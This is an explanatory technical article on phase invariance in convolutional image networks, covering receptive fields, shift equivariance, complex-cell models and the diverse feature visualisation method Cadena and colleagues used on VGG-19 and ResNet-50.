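# Phase invariance of texture units in convolutional networks, and the synthetic textures used to test it

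## Units, receptive fields and phase

Some units in image-recognition networks are phase invariant, meaning that each keeps responding strongly to its preferred texture wherever the texture's elements fall inside the patch of image that the unit covers. A phase-invariant unit that prefers stripes, for instance, responds about equally whether a dark or a bright stripe runs through the middle of its patch. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, tested for phase invariance in two networks that classify photographs, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They synthesised textures larger than the patch and measured how strongly a unit responded to crops from all over them. To their knowledge, nobody had reported phase invariance for individual units before. The idea came from neuroscience, where researchers have known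 since the 1960s that some cells in the visual cortex behave this way.

### Units and channels

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of small filters, and each filter slides across the output of the layer below. At every position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative (this last step is called rectification, or ReLU). A unit is the output of one filter at one position. The units that apply the same filter at different positions form a channel, or feature map.

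*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-19, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. It has 16 convolutional layers, in five blocks of 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, followed by three fully connected layers. The layer conv3_1 is the first in the third block. After each block, a max-pooling layer divides every channel into squares of 2×2 units and keeps only the largest value in each.

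Every filter in VGG-19 covers 3×3 positions and all the channels of the layer below. The input to conv3_1 has 128 channels, so each of its 256 filters has 3×3×128 = 1,152 weights. For an image of 224×224 pixels, each conv3_1 channel has 56×56 = 3,136 units, which all share the same weights. Apart from effects at the image border, one unit can therefore represent its whole channel. Cadena and colleagues relied on this when they gave the network an image exactly as large as the patch that one unit covers, which left a single unit per channel to measure.

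### Receptive fields and strides

A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect its output. In the first layer of VGG-19, each unit has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels. A unit in the second layer takes input from 3×3 first-layer units, whose receptive fields overlap, so its own receptive field is 5×5 pixels.

Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, give the rule for how the width of this patch grows. Each layer adds (k − 1) × j pixels, where k is the width of the layer's filter or pooling square and j is the product of the strides of all the layers below it. A layer's stride is the step by which its filter or pooling square moves, which in VGG-19 is one position for the convolutions and two for the pooling. The product of the strides up to a given layer is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring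 units of a channel there. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, call this product the effective stride, and it is the relevant stride when an image shifts.

At conv1_2 the receptive field is 5 pixels wide. The first pooling layer adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 pixel and doubles the distance between neighbouring units to 2 pixels. The next convolution adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 pixels, bringing the receptive field to 10 pixels. The second pooling layer doubles the distance again, so each convolution after it adds 8 pixels.

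| Layer of VGG-19 | Receptive field (pixels) | Distance between neighbouring units (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 5 | 1 |
| conv2_1 | 10 | 2 |
| conv2_2 | 14 | 2 |
| conv3_1 | 24 | 4 |
| conv3_2 | 32 | 4 |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 4 |
| conv3_4 | 48 | 4 |

Pixels inside the receptive field do not all influence the unit equally. In two stacked 3×3 layers, the centre pixel of the 5×5 patch can reach the unit by nine routes and a corner pixel by only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that in deep stacks a pixel's influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian, so only a fraction of the receptive field has a noticeable effect. A shift can therefore keep a pattern wholly inside the receptive field but move its decisive part from the centre, where it affects the unit strongly, to the edge, where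 it has very little effect.

Luo and colleagues call this smaller, influential region the "effective receptive field", but Le and Borji use the same phrase for the entire area that can affect the unit. The widths in the table are for the entire area.

### A plain stack and a residual network

VGG-19 is a plain stack, meaning that each layer receives only the output of the layer directly below. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that plain stacks stop improving as they get deeper. Their 34-layer plain network misclassified 28.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also had a higher error on the training images, so overfitting does not explain the difference.

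Their remedy was the residual connection. It carries the input x of a small group of layers around the group and adds it to the group's output:

y = F(x) + x

The layers in the group now only have to learn the correction F. If x is best left unchanged, training can push F towards zero. With these connections, the 34-layer network had an error of 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for its 18-layer counterpart.

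ResNet-50 begins with a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 max-pooling layer, each with a stride of two. Sixteen residual blocks follow, each with a 1×1, a 3×3 and another 1×1 convolution. The name conv3_1 refers to a block of three convolutions in ResNet-50 but to a single layer in VGG-19. He et al. report a single-model error of 20.7% for ResNet-50 and 24.4% for their VGG reference. ResNet-50 uses 3.8 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19.

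Residual connections also complicate the receptive field, since signals reach a unit by several routes of different widths. Araujo and colleagues take the widest route as the receptive field, provided all the routes have the same centre. By the same arithmetic, the first three residual blocks of ResNet-50 have receptive fields of 19, 27 and 35 pixels, and neighbouring units are 4 pixels apart in each block. But a unit at the end of the third block also receives a signal that has bypassed all three 3×3 convolutions and depends on a region only 11 pixels wide. These widths are in the range of blocks 2 and 3 of VGG-19, which is why Cadena and colleagues could compare the early layers of the two networks.

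### Shift equivariance and phase invariance

Convolution makes every channel shift-equivariant, a property that is easy to confuse with phase invariance. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) defines a feature extractor as shift-equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A channel applies the same filter everywhere, so when a pattern moves one pixel to the right, the channel's responses to it also move one pixel to the right.

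A row of pixels that repeats the values 0, 0, 1, 1 is a convenient test. Its stripes have a period of four pixels, so a shift of one pixel to the right is a quarter of a period. A channel that applies the filter (−1, −1, 1, 1) at every pixel and sets negative results to zero gives 2 where a dark pair of pixels lies under the left half of the filter and a bright pair under the right half, and 0 everywhere else. A second channel could give 2 for these stripes at any offset and 0 for a uniform grey row by combining several stripe filters with different offsets.

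| | Eight neighbouring units, before the shift | The same units, after a quarter-period shift |
|---|---|---|
| First channel | 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| Second channel | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Both channels are shift-equivariant. In the first, the row of responses has moved one place to the right, and in the second the same move makes no visible difference. The response of the leftmost unit drops from 2 to 0 in the first channel but stays at 2 in the second, so only the unit in the second channel is phase-invariant. That unit also does not respond to the grey row, which matters because a unit that gave the same output for every image would pass any test of invariance without detecting anything.

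When equivariance holds exactly, reading along the channel with the texture held still can replace moving the texture under one unit, because both produce the same set of responses. A phase-invariant unit is then one whose channel is uniformly active over its preferred texture.

The shortcut fails once the network has subsampled, as Zhang shows with the same stripes. Max-pooling in pairs turns 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the stripes are first shifted by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which no shift of the first result can produce. If they are shifted by two pixels, it is 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the first result moved by one place. Equivariance holds only for shifts that are multiples of the stride. Zhang measured this in a 13-layer VGG network trained on small images. Before the first pooling layer, equivariance was perfect for every shift. After that layer, it held only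 for multiples of a number that doubled with each further pooling.

In VGG-19, neighboring units in a channel are 1, 2 and 4 pixels apart in blocks 1, 2 and 3. A texture can therefore have 4×4 = 16 pixel alignments relative to the grid of units in block 3, and reading along a channel covers only one of them. To measure how a single unit responds to the other 15, a researcher has to shift the image pixel by pixel.

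The image border is another exception. VGG-19 pads each layer's input with zeros so that the channels keep their size. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) found that some of the network's channels, at least from conv3_1 onwards, are strongly active only along their edges. They suspected that the zero padding causes this.

### The phase of a grating and of a texture

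The word "phase" comes from gratings, which are regular stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. If x is the position across the stripes and T is their period, the brightness varies as cos(2πx/T + φ), and the angle φ is the phase. Shifting the grating by a distance d changes the phase by 360° × d/T. A shift of a quarter period changes it by 90°, a shift of half a period changes it by 180° and swaps dark for bright, and a shift of a full period leaves the grating unchanged.

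Most textures have no such angle. Gravel and fur never repeat exactly, and two crops from the same photograph of gravel may match in almost no pixels. They do share statistics, such as how often edges of a given size and orientation occur, and which of them tend to occur together. Gatys and colleagues define a texture as stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same everywhere. They describe a texture by multiplying the responses of two channels at each position and summing the products over all positions, for every pair of channels in a layer. These sums record which features occur together but not where.

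The phase of a texture is the two-dimensional offset of its elements relative to the receptive field. A texture unit responds selectively to a texture, and its response depends little on this offset. A shape unit responds to a particular structure at a particular place in its receptive field, such as a circular contour in the lower half, and its response falls when the structure moves away.

### Simple and complex cells

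Hubel and Wiesel divided the cells of the mammalian primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing, into simple and complex cells. *A Multi-Stage Model for Fundamental Functional Properties in Primary Visual Cortex* summarises their criterion as follows. A simple cell has separate regions in its receptive field, some where it responds when light appears and others where it responds when light disappears. A complex cell responds to both events at each location. Both kinds of cell respond most strongly to stripes of a particular orientation.

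A simple cell fires strongly when the stripes of a grating line up with the regions of its receptive field. If the grating shifts by a quarter period, half of each bright stripe falls on the wrong region, and an idealised simple cell stops firing. A complex cell keeps firing at much the same rate. When the grating drifts steadily, a simple cell's firing rises and falls as each bright stripe crosses its receptive field, while a complex cell fires throughout.

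Physiologists measure phase sensitivity with the ratio F1/F0. F0 is the cell's average response to a drifting grating, minus its spontaneous activity, and F1 is the amplitude of the response at the drift frequency. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* classifies cells with a ratio above 1 as simple and those with a ratio below 1 as complex. A linear filter with rectification, a fair approximation of a simple cell, responds to the grating with the positive halves of a cosine. Its F0 is 1/π of its peak response, or about 32%, and its F1 is half the peak, so the ratio is π/2, or about 1.57. A perfectly phase-invariant cell has a ratio of 0.

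Real cells range between these cases. In the primate recordings of *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells*, the ratios fell into two groups with a gap at 1. But a cell's class can depend on the contrast at which it is measured. *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex* cites recordings from cats and monkeys in which some neurons were phase-invariant at high contrast and phase-sensitive at low contrast. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* used intracellular recordings and found similar changes in the cells' voltage below the firing threshold.

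### Activation maximisation

A physiologist has to guess which stimuli to try, but in an artificial network researchers can calculate how a small change in each pixel of an image would alter a unit's output. Activation maximisation uses these derivatives. It starts from random noise, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeats this step until the output stops rising. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, warn that without constraints this procedure tends to produce images full of fine, meaningless noise that still activate the unit strongly, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother or more natural images. They also distinguish between maximising one unit at one position and maximising a whole channel.

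Neither version shows whether a unit is phase-invariant. For a simple cell, the search for a single best image ends at a small patch of stripes with the right orientation, spacing and phase. A single search on a complex cell also returns one patch of stripes. A complex cell in a real brain or network is unlikely to be perfectly invariant, and Cadena and colleagues point out that even a slight preference for one phase tends to draw the search to that phase. When they ran six searches on a model of such a cell, four ended at the image that drove it most strongly. Maximising a whole channel produces a repeating pattern whether or not its individual units are phase-invariant, because the image has to drive units at every position. The two channels in the stripe example could both end up with stripes. Cadena and colleagues therefore studied single units, searching for a set of images that all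 drive the same unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible.

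## How a unit can become indifferent to phase

No linear filter that responds to a grating can respond equally at every phase, because its response follows a cosine as the grating shifts. Adding several such filters only produces another linear filter. A phase-invariant unit therefore needs several filters and a nonlinear step before it combines them. Neuroscientists have two standard accounts of how complex cells do this. The energy model adds the squared responses of two filters, and Hubel and Wiesel's model adds the rectified responses of many. Networks such as VGG-19 rectify but do not square, so their units can implement Hubel and Wiesel's model directly but can only approximate the energy model.

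### The energy model

Adelson and Bergen proposed the energy model in 1985. It uses two Gabor filters, which are patches of stripes that fade out towards their edges. The two filters have the same orientation and spacing, but their stripes are offset from each other by a quarter of a period.

Let g(x) be the fading envelope and k = 2π/T, where T is the period of the stripes. The first filter is g(x) cos(kx), and the grating is cos(kx + p), where p is its phase. The filter's response is the sum over x of their product, which a standard identity splits in two:

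g(x) cos(kx) cos(kx + p) = ½ g(x) cos(p) + ½ g(x) cos(2kx + p)

The last term oscillates twice as fast as the grating, and its sum is close to zero if the filter covers a few stripes. What remains is a constant times cos(p). For the second filter, cos(kx + 90°) replaces cos(kx), and the same steps give the same constant times cos(p − 90°), which is sin(p). If the constant is scaled to 1, the squares of the two responses add up to the same value at every phase:

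cos²(p) + sin²(p) = 1

At a phase of 30°, for example, the responses are 0.87 and 0.50, and their squares are 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. The two responses are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Shifting the grating moves the point around the circle without changing its distance from the centre. This distance is also the modulus of the complex number cos(p) + i sin(p), so engineers often treat the two filters as the real and imaginary parts of one complex filter. The unit stays selective, because stripes of the wrong orientation or spacing give a much smaller circle, and a uniform grey image makes both responses zero.

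The invariance depends on the quarter-period offset. If the filters are 80° apart instead of 90°, the sum of squares varies with phase, and its minimum is 0.70 of its peak.

### Pooling over rectified filters

In Hubel and Wiesel's model, a complex cell adds up the outputs of several simple cells that prefer different phases. Those outputs must be rectified first, because four linear filters a quarter of a period apart respond as cos(p), sin(p), −cos(p) and −sin(p), which always add up to zero. With negative responses set to zero, the first and third add up to |cos(p)| and the other two to |sin(p)|. The total is 1 when the grating lines up with one of the filters and √2, or about 1.41, when it lies halfway between two of them, so it never drops below about 71% of its peak.

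The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of evenly spaced filters. All values are shares of the peak response. The last column is for a unit that takes the largest response instead of the sum.

| Rectified filters | Spacing | Lowest sum | Average sum | Lowest maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | half a period | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | a third | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
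| 4 | a quarter | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 8 | an eighth | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Oddly, a sum over three filters varies less with phase than a sum over four. The sum dips at each phase where a filter switches on or off. With four filters, each one switches off at the phase where its opposite switches on, so the sum has four deep dips per cycle. Three filters switch at six different phases, which gives six shallower dips.

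These figures assume equal weights and perfectly even spacing. When Cadena and colleagues simulated a pooling model with some variability in both, its response still stayed above 80% of the maximum at all phases. It is less certain whether real complex cells work this way. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) cites recordings suggesting that simple cells directly drive many complex cells. It also cites a rival proposal in which simple and complex cells are the low-gain and high-gain limits of one circuit.

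The pooled filters can differ in shape, as the two in the energy model do, or they can be copies of one filter at different positions. *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell* (2020) calls these phase models and position models, respectively. Position pooling is easy to implement in a convolutional network because every channel already consists of such copies. Averaging a rectified channel over a whole period gives 1/π times the amplitude of the oscillation, whatever the phase. *Building a Regular Decision Boundary with Deep Networks* (2017) uses this relation to suggest that rectification followed by average pooling may have the same effect as a modulus. It also reports that a network can classify well without removing phase, so good accuracy alone is not evidence that a network has phase-invariant units.

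### When max pooling approximates a modulus

Max pooling over neighbouring positions can also remove phase. In *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022), Leterme, Polisano and colleagues worked out when it does. Many first-layer filters in trained networks look like Gabor filters. The researchers treated each of these as the real part of a complex filter, constructed the missing imaginary part, and asked whether max pooling the real filter's output gives roughly the modulus of the complex filter's output.

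Close to a point x, the response of the real filter at a small displacement h is approximately

M(x) cos(ν·h − η(x))

where M is the modulus, ν is the filter's frequency and orientation written as a vector, and η is the local phase. If the pooling window contains a displacement at which the cosine equals 1, the maximum is M, and the phase has dropped out. The window has to be at least one period wide for this. It also has to be much narrower than the distance over which M itself changes, which requires a filter that covers several stripes.

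A pooling layer takes the maximum over a few separate units, usually a 3×3 square, and the peak of the cosine may fall between them. In ResNet, the first convolution has a stride of two, so neighboring units are 2 pixels apart. How close the maximum comes to the peak depends on how many different phases the units sample. The last column of the table gives the expected squared error relative to the modulus, calculated with the formula that Leterme and colleagues derived.

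| Stripes that the filter prefers | Different phases among nine units | Lowest maximum, as a share of M | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, period 4 pixels | 2 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Vertical, period 6 pixels | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 18° from vertical, period 5.7 pixels | 9 | 0.94 | 0.0007 |

For vertical stripes, moving up or down does not change the phase, so the three rows of the square sample the same phases. If the stripes are tilted slightly, each of the nine units samples a different phase. Pooling works worst for filters whose period matches the spacing of the units. In AlexNet, an older network with a first stride of four, all nine units sample the same phase of vertical stripes with a period of 4 pixels, so pooling adds no invariance. For most frequencies and orientations, however, the expected error is close to zero.

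Leterme and colleagues tested the prediction on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using a fixed set of Gabor-like wavelet filters instead of a trained network. Max pooling and the modulus differed most near the predicted frequencies. When each photograph was shifted sideways by one pixel, the modulus barely changed for any filter, but the max-pooled outputs were generally unstable at the frequencies where they differed from the modulus. Filters that mostly blur the image in the direction of the shift were stable with either method.

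The argument is weaker for trained networks because it rests on an unproven conjecture about the size of the approximation error. It also assumes that each filter has the same pattern in all three colour channels and is confined to a narrow band of frequencies. Leterme and colleagues counted 26 Gabor-like channels out of 64 in AlexNet and 22 out of 64 in ResNet-34. On average, only 67% of these channels' energy in AlexNet and 76% in ResNet-34 lay within the required band.

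The 2×2 pooling squares of VGG-19 sample even fewer phases. In the first pooling layer, the units are 1 pixel apart, so for vertical stripes with a period of 4 pixels they sample two phases, 90° apart. After pooling, the output of a rectified filter would still be zero for a quarter of the cycle. In the second pooling layer, the units are 2 pixels apart and sample opposite phases of the same stripes, so the maximum at phase p is |cos(p)|, which still reaches zero twice per cycle.

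The weights of later filters can supply the missing phases. A conv3_1 filter spans three neighbouring positions, which are 4 pixels apart in the image. With equal positive weights on one input channel, it could add up that channel's responses to stripes with a period of 12 pixels at three evenly spaced phases. If each response were a rectified cosine of the phase, the sum would never drop below 0.87 of its peak.

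### Subsampling makes small shifts matter

Strides and pooling layers discard positions, which can undo the invariance that pooling over positions would otherwise provide. The stripe channel that responded with 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 has an average response of 0.5, and shifting the stripes does not change this average. If the next layer receives only every second unit, it gets 2, 0, 2, 0, with an average of 1. When the stripes move one pixel to the right, it gets 0, 0, 0, 0. Moving them another pixel brings the average back to 1. A unit that averages over this subsampled channel therefore alternates between responding strongly and not responding each time the stripes move by just a quarter of a period.

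The damage depends on whether the network subsamples before or after it removes phase. The channel that gives 2 everywhere loses no information when half of its units are removed. More generally, the output of a real Gabor filter oscillates as fast as the stripes, but the modulus of the corresponding complex filter's output follows the slower changes in their contrast, which a coarser grid can still capture. According to Leterme and colleagues, if the network keeps every m-th position and the filter's frequencies lie in a band of width κ ≤ 2π/m, any shift leaves the total energy of the modulus channel unchanged.

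The values at individual positions can still change. For a shift of u pixels along one axis, Leterme and colleagues prove that the overall change is at most κu/2 times the channel's norm. They took κ = π/4 for AlexNet's Gabor-like filters, so the bound for a one-pixel shift is about 39% of the norm. This bound is loose, and the near-zero changes they measured are better evidence of stability.

To stabilize subsampling, Zhang blurred each channel first, which also removes fine detail. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) describes an alternative layer that applies complex filters and takes the modulus of their outputs before rectifying.

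### From stripes to a grid

One texture unit that Cadena and colleagues found in conv3_1 responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The grid's position and rotation hardly affect the unit's response, but the spacing and colour of its lines do. Pooling over the phases of a single set of stripes cannot explain such a unit.

A grid consists of vertical and horizontal lines. Moving it sideways changes only the phase of the vertical lines, and moving it up or down changes only the phase of the horizontal ones. A unit could therefore apply the energy model to each orientation separately and add the results, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 at every offset. Vertical stripes alone would still give 1, so to respond only to the grid, the unit has to subtract a constant of about 1 before it rectifies.

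This subtraction magnifies any unevenness in the pooling. If the unit pools four rectified filters per orientation, each sum can drop to 0.71 of its peak. The total then varies between 1.41 and 2, and the response after the subtraction varies between 0.41 and 1. With eight filters per orientation, the response never drops below 0.85. A unit that requires both sets of lines therefore needs much more even pooling than one that responds to stripes alone.

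Rotation invariance requires another stage. If a unit added up the pooled responses for all orientations, it could not distinguish a grid from two sets of lines that cross at 45°. To detect a grid at any rotation, a unit would have to combine earlier units that each detect a grid at one rotation. These earlier units only need to cover 90°, since a grid turned by 90° looks the same.

An energy model also gives the same output for dark lines on a bright background as for bright lines on a dark one, because squaring removes the sign of a response. Summing rectified filter responses over positions may not help. The filter (1, −2, 1) detects a dark pixel between two bright ones. On a row that repeats 1, 1, 0, 1, its rectified responses are 0, 0, 2, 0. On the inverted row, which repeats 0, 0, 1, 0, they are 0, 1, 0, 1, so both sums are 2. Subtracting 1 from each response before rectification leaves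 a sum of 1 for the dark line and 0 for the bright one. Taking the maximum of the original responses also distinguishes them, giving 2 for the dark line and 1 for the bright one.

The same difficulty appears in terms of frequencies, because a thin line is a combination of stripes at several frequencies with aligned phases, and an energy model discards this alignment. *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) points out that artificial textures improve when their statistics include the relations between phases at different frequencies. It shows that rectified filter responses can capture these relations, so a network can discard the position of a texture without losing the structure of its elements.

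Filter pairs are less useful for textures without lines. *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell* notes that phase is harder to define in two dimensions, and that it is unclear what the quarter-period partner of a curved edge would be. Position pooling avoids this problem but needs more inputs. A unit has to pool 16 positions to cover four horizontal and four vertical offsets of a spot. For gravel, a unit can only average over many stones. If the stones fell independently, the number in a patch averaging 16 stones would vary by about 25%.

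A unit built from phase-invariant parts is not always a texture unit. Cadena and colleagues built a toy corner detector from two energy models, one for a horizontal edge and one for a vertical edge, each at a fixed place. Either edge can move slightly without reducing the response, but the corner as a whole has to stay in place.

### Evidence for this wiring in trained networks

The trigonometry shows that rectified filters can produce phase invariance, but it is still a conjecture that VGG-19's texture units work this way. Cadena and colleagues measured the units' responses but did not trace the weights that produce them. They found that units in a randomly weighted copy of the network were much less invariant, so the architecture alone does not explain the texture units' invariance.

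The closest match is in InceptionV1, another network trained on ImageNet. Some of its second-layer units have positive weights from several first-layer Gabor filters with similar orientations, including pairs that detect the same pattern with dark and bright swapped. These units respond similarly when an edge's exact position changes or its dark and bright sides swap. The second layer's filters are 1×1, so they combine channels at a single position.

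In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that line-like units with this tolerance feed into a unit for small circles, with weights that rotate with each input's preferred orientation. They also found units for hatched textures that come in rotated copies and repeat after 90°, as grid detectors should. But they selected some of their examples for particularly clean weights, so the examples give little evidence of how common this wiring is.

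*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) examines a different invariance, to the size of a feature. Longon looked for channels where the input to a residual block is strongest for a small version of a feature and the contribution from the block's own layers is strongest for a larger one. The residual connection adds the two, so the output responds to both sizes. About 18% of the channels in each of two blocks met his criteria. Replacing their activity with its average reduced accuracy on rescaled images more than doing the same to randomly chosen channels. The effect was small, and Longon calls the findings tentative.

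Two studies outside image recognition show that training can produce the components needed for phase pooling. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examined a network that adds numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as on a clock. Its rectified neurons form groups that share a frequency, and in the group that the study plots, the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. However, the network uses this spread to compute the answer, and the result retains the phase.

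*Neural Phase Correlation* (2026) trained pairs of filters to align images. The architecture fixed only the pairing and the length of each filter, yet training made the two filters in a pair orthogonal, like the cosine and sine filters of the energy model. However, VGG-19 has no such built-in pairing.

*Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network* (2010) shows how a researcher might settle the question. It fitted a Gabor function to each simple-cell filter in a trained network, then plotted the position and orientation of the filters that fed each invariant cell, along with the strength of each connection. For a texture unit in conv3_1, the same analysis would have to pass through four earlier convolutions and two pooling layers. The researcher would also need to test causation by removing the inputs for some phases and checking whether the response drops at those phases.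 Nobody appears to have published such an analysis for VGG-19.

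## Finding many different images that drive one unit

When a unit is imperfectly phase invariant, repeated searches by activation maximisation tend to end at its best phase, which hides the invariance. Only a perfectly invariant unit, such as an energy model, has no best phase, so searches from different random images can end at different phases and reveal the invariance.

To get more varied images, some researchers had started the search from different random noise or from different photographs that activated the unit, and others had sampled images from a generative model. But these methods don't stop two searches from ending at the same image. Cadena and colleagues optimised six images together and rewarded the set for being varied. The resulting images are the unit's diverse templates, which are later used as the standard for judging its response to texture crops.

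### The objective

The search starts from n images of white noise, x₁ to xₙ, each as large as the unit's receptive field. Gradient ascent then changes all of them at once to maximise

L = Σᵢ y(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ minᵢ,ⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y(x) is the unit's output for image x, P(x) is the probability of x under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images. The constants α and λ weight the second and third terms.

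The first term is ordinary activation maximisation, applied to every image in the set. Maximising this term alone would keep raising the images' contrast, so Cadena and colleagues fixed each image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. They measured pixel values relative to the ImageNet average, so a uniform patch of the average colour has a norm of zero. They set the norm to half the average for ImageNet patches of the same size because the synthesised patterns tend to fill only the centre of the patch.

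The second term favours images that resemble photographs. It uses PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the probability of an image by multiplying the probabilities of its pixels, each predicted from neighbouring pixels that come earlier in a fixed order. This works for patches of any size. OpenAI had trained the network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The researchers set α to 0.0005 after inspecting images produced with different values, and used it in all their experiments.

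The third term rewards variety. For a unit in conv3_1, d is the Euclidean distance between the two images' activations in conv2_2, the preceding convolutional layer. This distance was meant to capture perceptual differences that pixel values may miss. However, the search would gain little from including a change that conv2_2 ignores.

Cadena and colleagues ran the gradient ascent with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. They used a learning rate of 0.1 and up to 1,000 steps. They also divided each spatial-frequency component of the gradient by √f, where f is its frequency, which shrinks high frequencies more than low ones. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explain that this rescaling counters fine patterns that strided convolutions and pooling create in the gradient, which can end up dominating the image. Rescaling the gradient doesn't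 change the objective, but they leave open whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different images.

### Why the smallest distance

The third term depends only on the two most similar images in the set. Each step makes these two less similar, until another pair becomes the most similar.

Cadena and colleagues argue that the average distance would not work as well. For an energy model, half the images could end up at one phase and the other half at the opposite phase. The average distance would be high, but the set would contain only two distinct images.

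The striped patches that drive an energy model equally form a circle in image space, with phase as the angle, so simple geometry can test this argument. The table compares three arrangements of six images. Distances are straight-line lengths between points on the circle, in units of its radius.

| Arrangement of the six images | Average phase difference | Average distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
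| Three at each of two opposite phases | 108° | 1.20 | 0 |
| Two at each of three phases, 120° apart | 96° | 1.39 | 0 |
| One at each of six phases, 60° apart | 108° | 1.49 | 1 |

Evenly spaced images and two opposite clusters have the same average phase difference for any even number of images, and even spacing gives a larger average straight-line distance. According to the paper, even spacing gives a smaller average distance when there are more than four images, which is incorrect.

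The smallest distance is still the better choice, because an average barely penalises duplicates. In the second arrangement, where every image appears twice, the average distance is only 7% lower than with even spacing, while the smallest distance falls from 1 to 0.

### Choosing λ

The weight λ controls the trade-off between activation and variety. Cadena and colleagues tried 11 values, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48. For each unit, they kept the largest value at which the set's mean activation stayed above a threshold. They set this threshold at 90% of the maximum for VGG-19 and ResNet-50, based on visual inspection. For the model complex cell they used 80%, since its response falls to about that level at its weakest phases.

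Because the threshold applies to the mean, a set can pass with one weak image. If five images reach the maximum, the sixth can be as low as 40% of it.

The researchers first tested the method on the pooling model of a complex cell, where they knew the right answer. At λ = 2, the phases of the six images were evenly spaced around the circle. At higher values of λ, some of the images drove the cell poorly. For a model simple cell, which tolerates no change of phase, the curve of activation against diversity had a different shape.

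This test was relatively easy because the model cell has only one invariance, and six images can cover a circle in steps of 60°. A texture can shift both horizontally and vertically, so covering both directions at the same spacing would take 6×6 = 36 images. Six templates can show that a texture unit tolerates shifts, but they sample only a few of the possible offsets.

### Trained and random weights

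Like the model complex cell, most units in conv3_1 of VGG-19 allowed their images to become much more varied before the mean activation fell below 90%. But some tolerance is expected in any network of this kind. Each conv3_1 unit adds up 1,152 weighted inputs, so a rise in some can cancel a fall in others.

To find out how much of the invariance came from training, Cadena and colleagues repeated the procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights. They rescaled each unit's results so that its activation and smallest distance were both 1 at λ = 0. All 256 trained units in conv3_1 were more invariant than the random ones. In the trained network, the diversity term at least doubled the smallest distance while keeping the mean activation above 90%, and for some units it increased the distance up to 100-fold. It had no such effect in the random network. The researchers found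 the same difference in all seven layers they examined, from conv1_2 to conv3_4.

A unit with a 100-fold increase is not necessarily 50 times as invariant as one with a two-fold increase. If the searches without a diversity term all end at nearly the same image, the smallest distance is close to zero, and even a moderate spread is a large multiple of it. The rescaling could also make a random unit look less invariant if its images were already far apart at λ = 0. Still, the control shows that the procedure does not produce such large increases in every network with this architecture.

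### A grid and a circle

Channel 13 in conv3_1 contains the grid unit from the previous section. Its templates differ in the position and angle of the grid and in the colour of the background. Cadena and colleagues called units like this texture detectors.

The templates for channel 22 show a circular contour that varies in size and colour but always lies in the lower half of the receptive field. Brightness rises and falls like a wave across the contour, and the phase of this wave differs between templates. Mixing several templates can therefore produce circles of other sizes and colours. The researchers called such units shape detectors and described their tolerance as "local diffeomorphic", meaning that the pattern can stretch or bend smoothly but has to stay in place.

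Both units tolerate some changes of phase. The shape unit still responds when a piece of the contour moves slightly and the circle as a whole stays in place, whereas the texture unit still responds when the entire grid moves.

These labels began as visual judgements, and Cadena and colleagues regard the two units as extremes of a spectrum. The templates also vary in several ways at once. If two templates for the grid unit differ in position, angle and background colour, their high activations do not show how the unit would respond to a change in position alone.

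At about the same time, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed a similar diversity term. Their article includes a unit whose single optimised image looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some of the more varied images had no eyes, but they shared a fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour, broadly supported the idea that it responds to this texture. But the researchers warn that the diversity term can also add unrelated details or make the images differ in unnatural ways.

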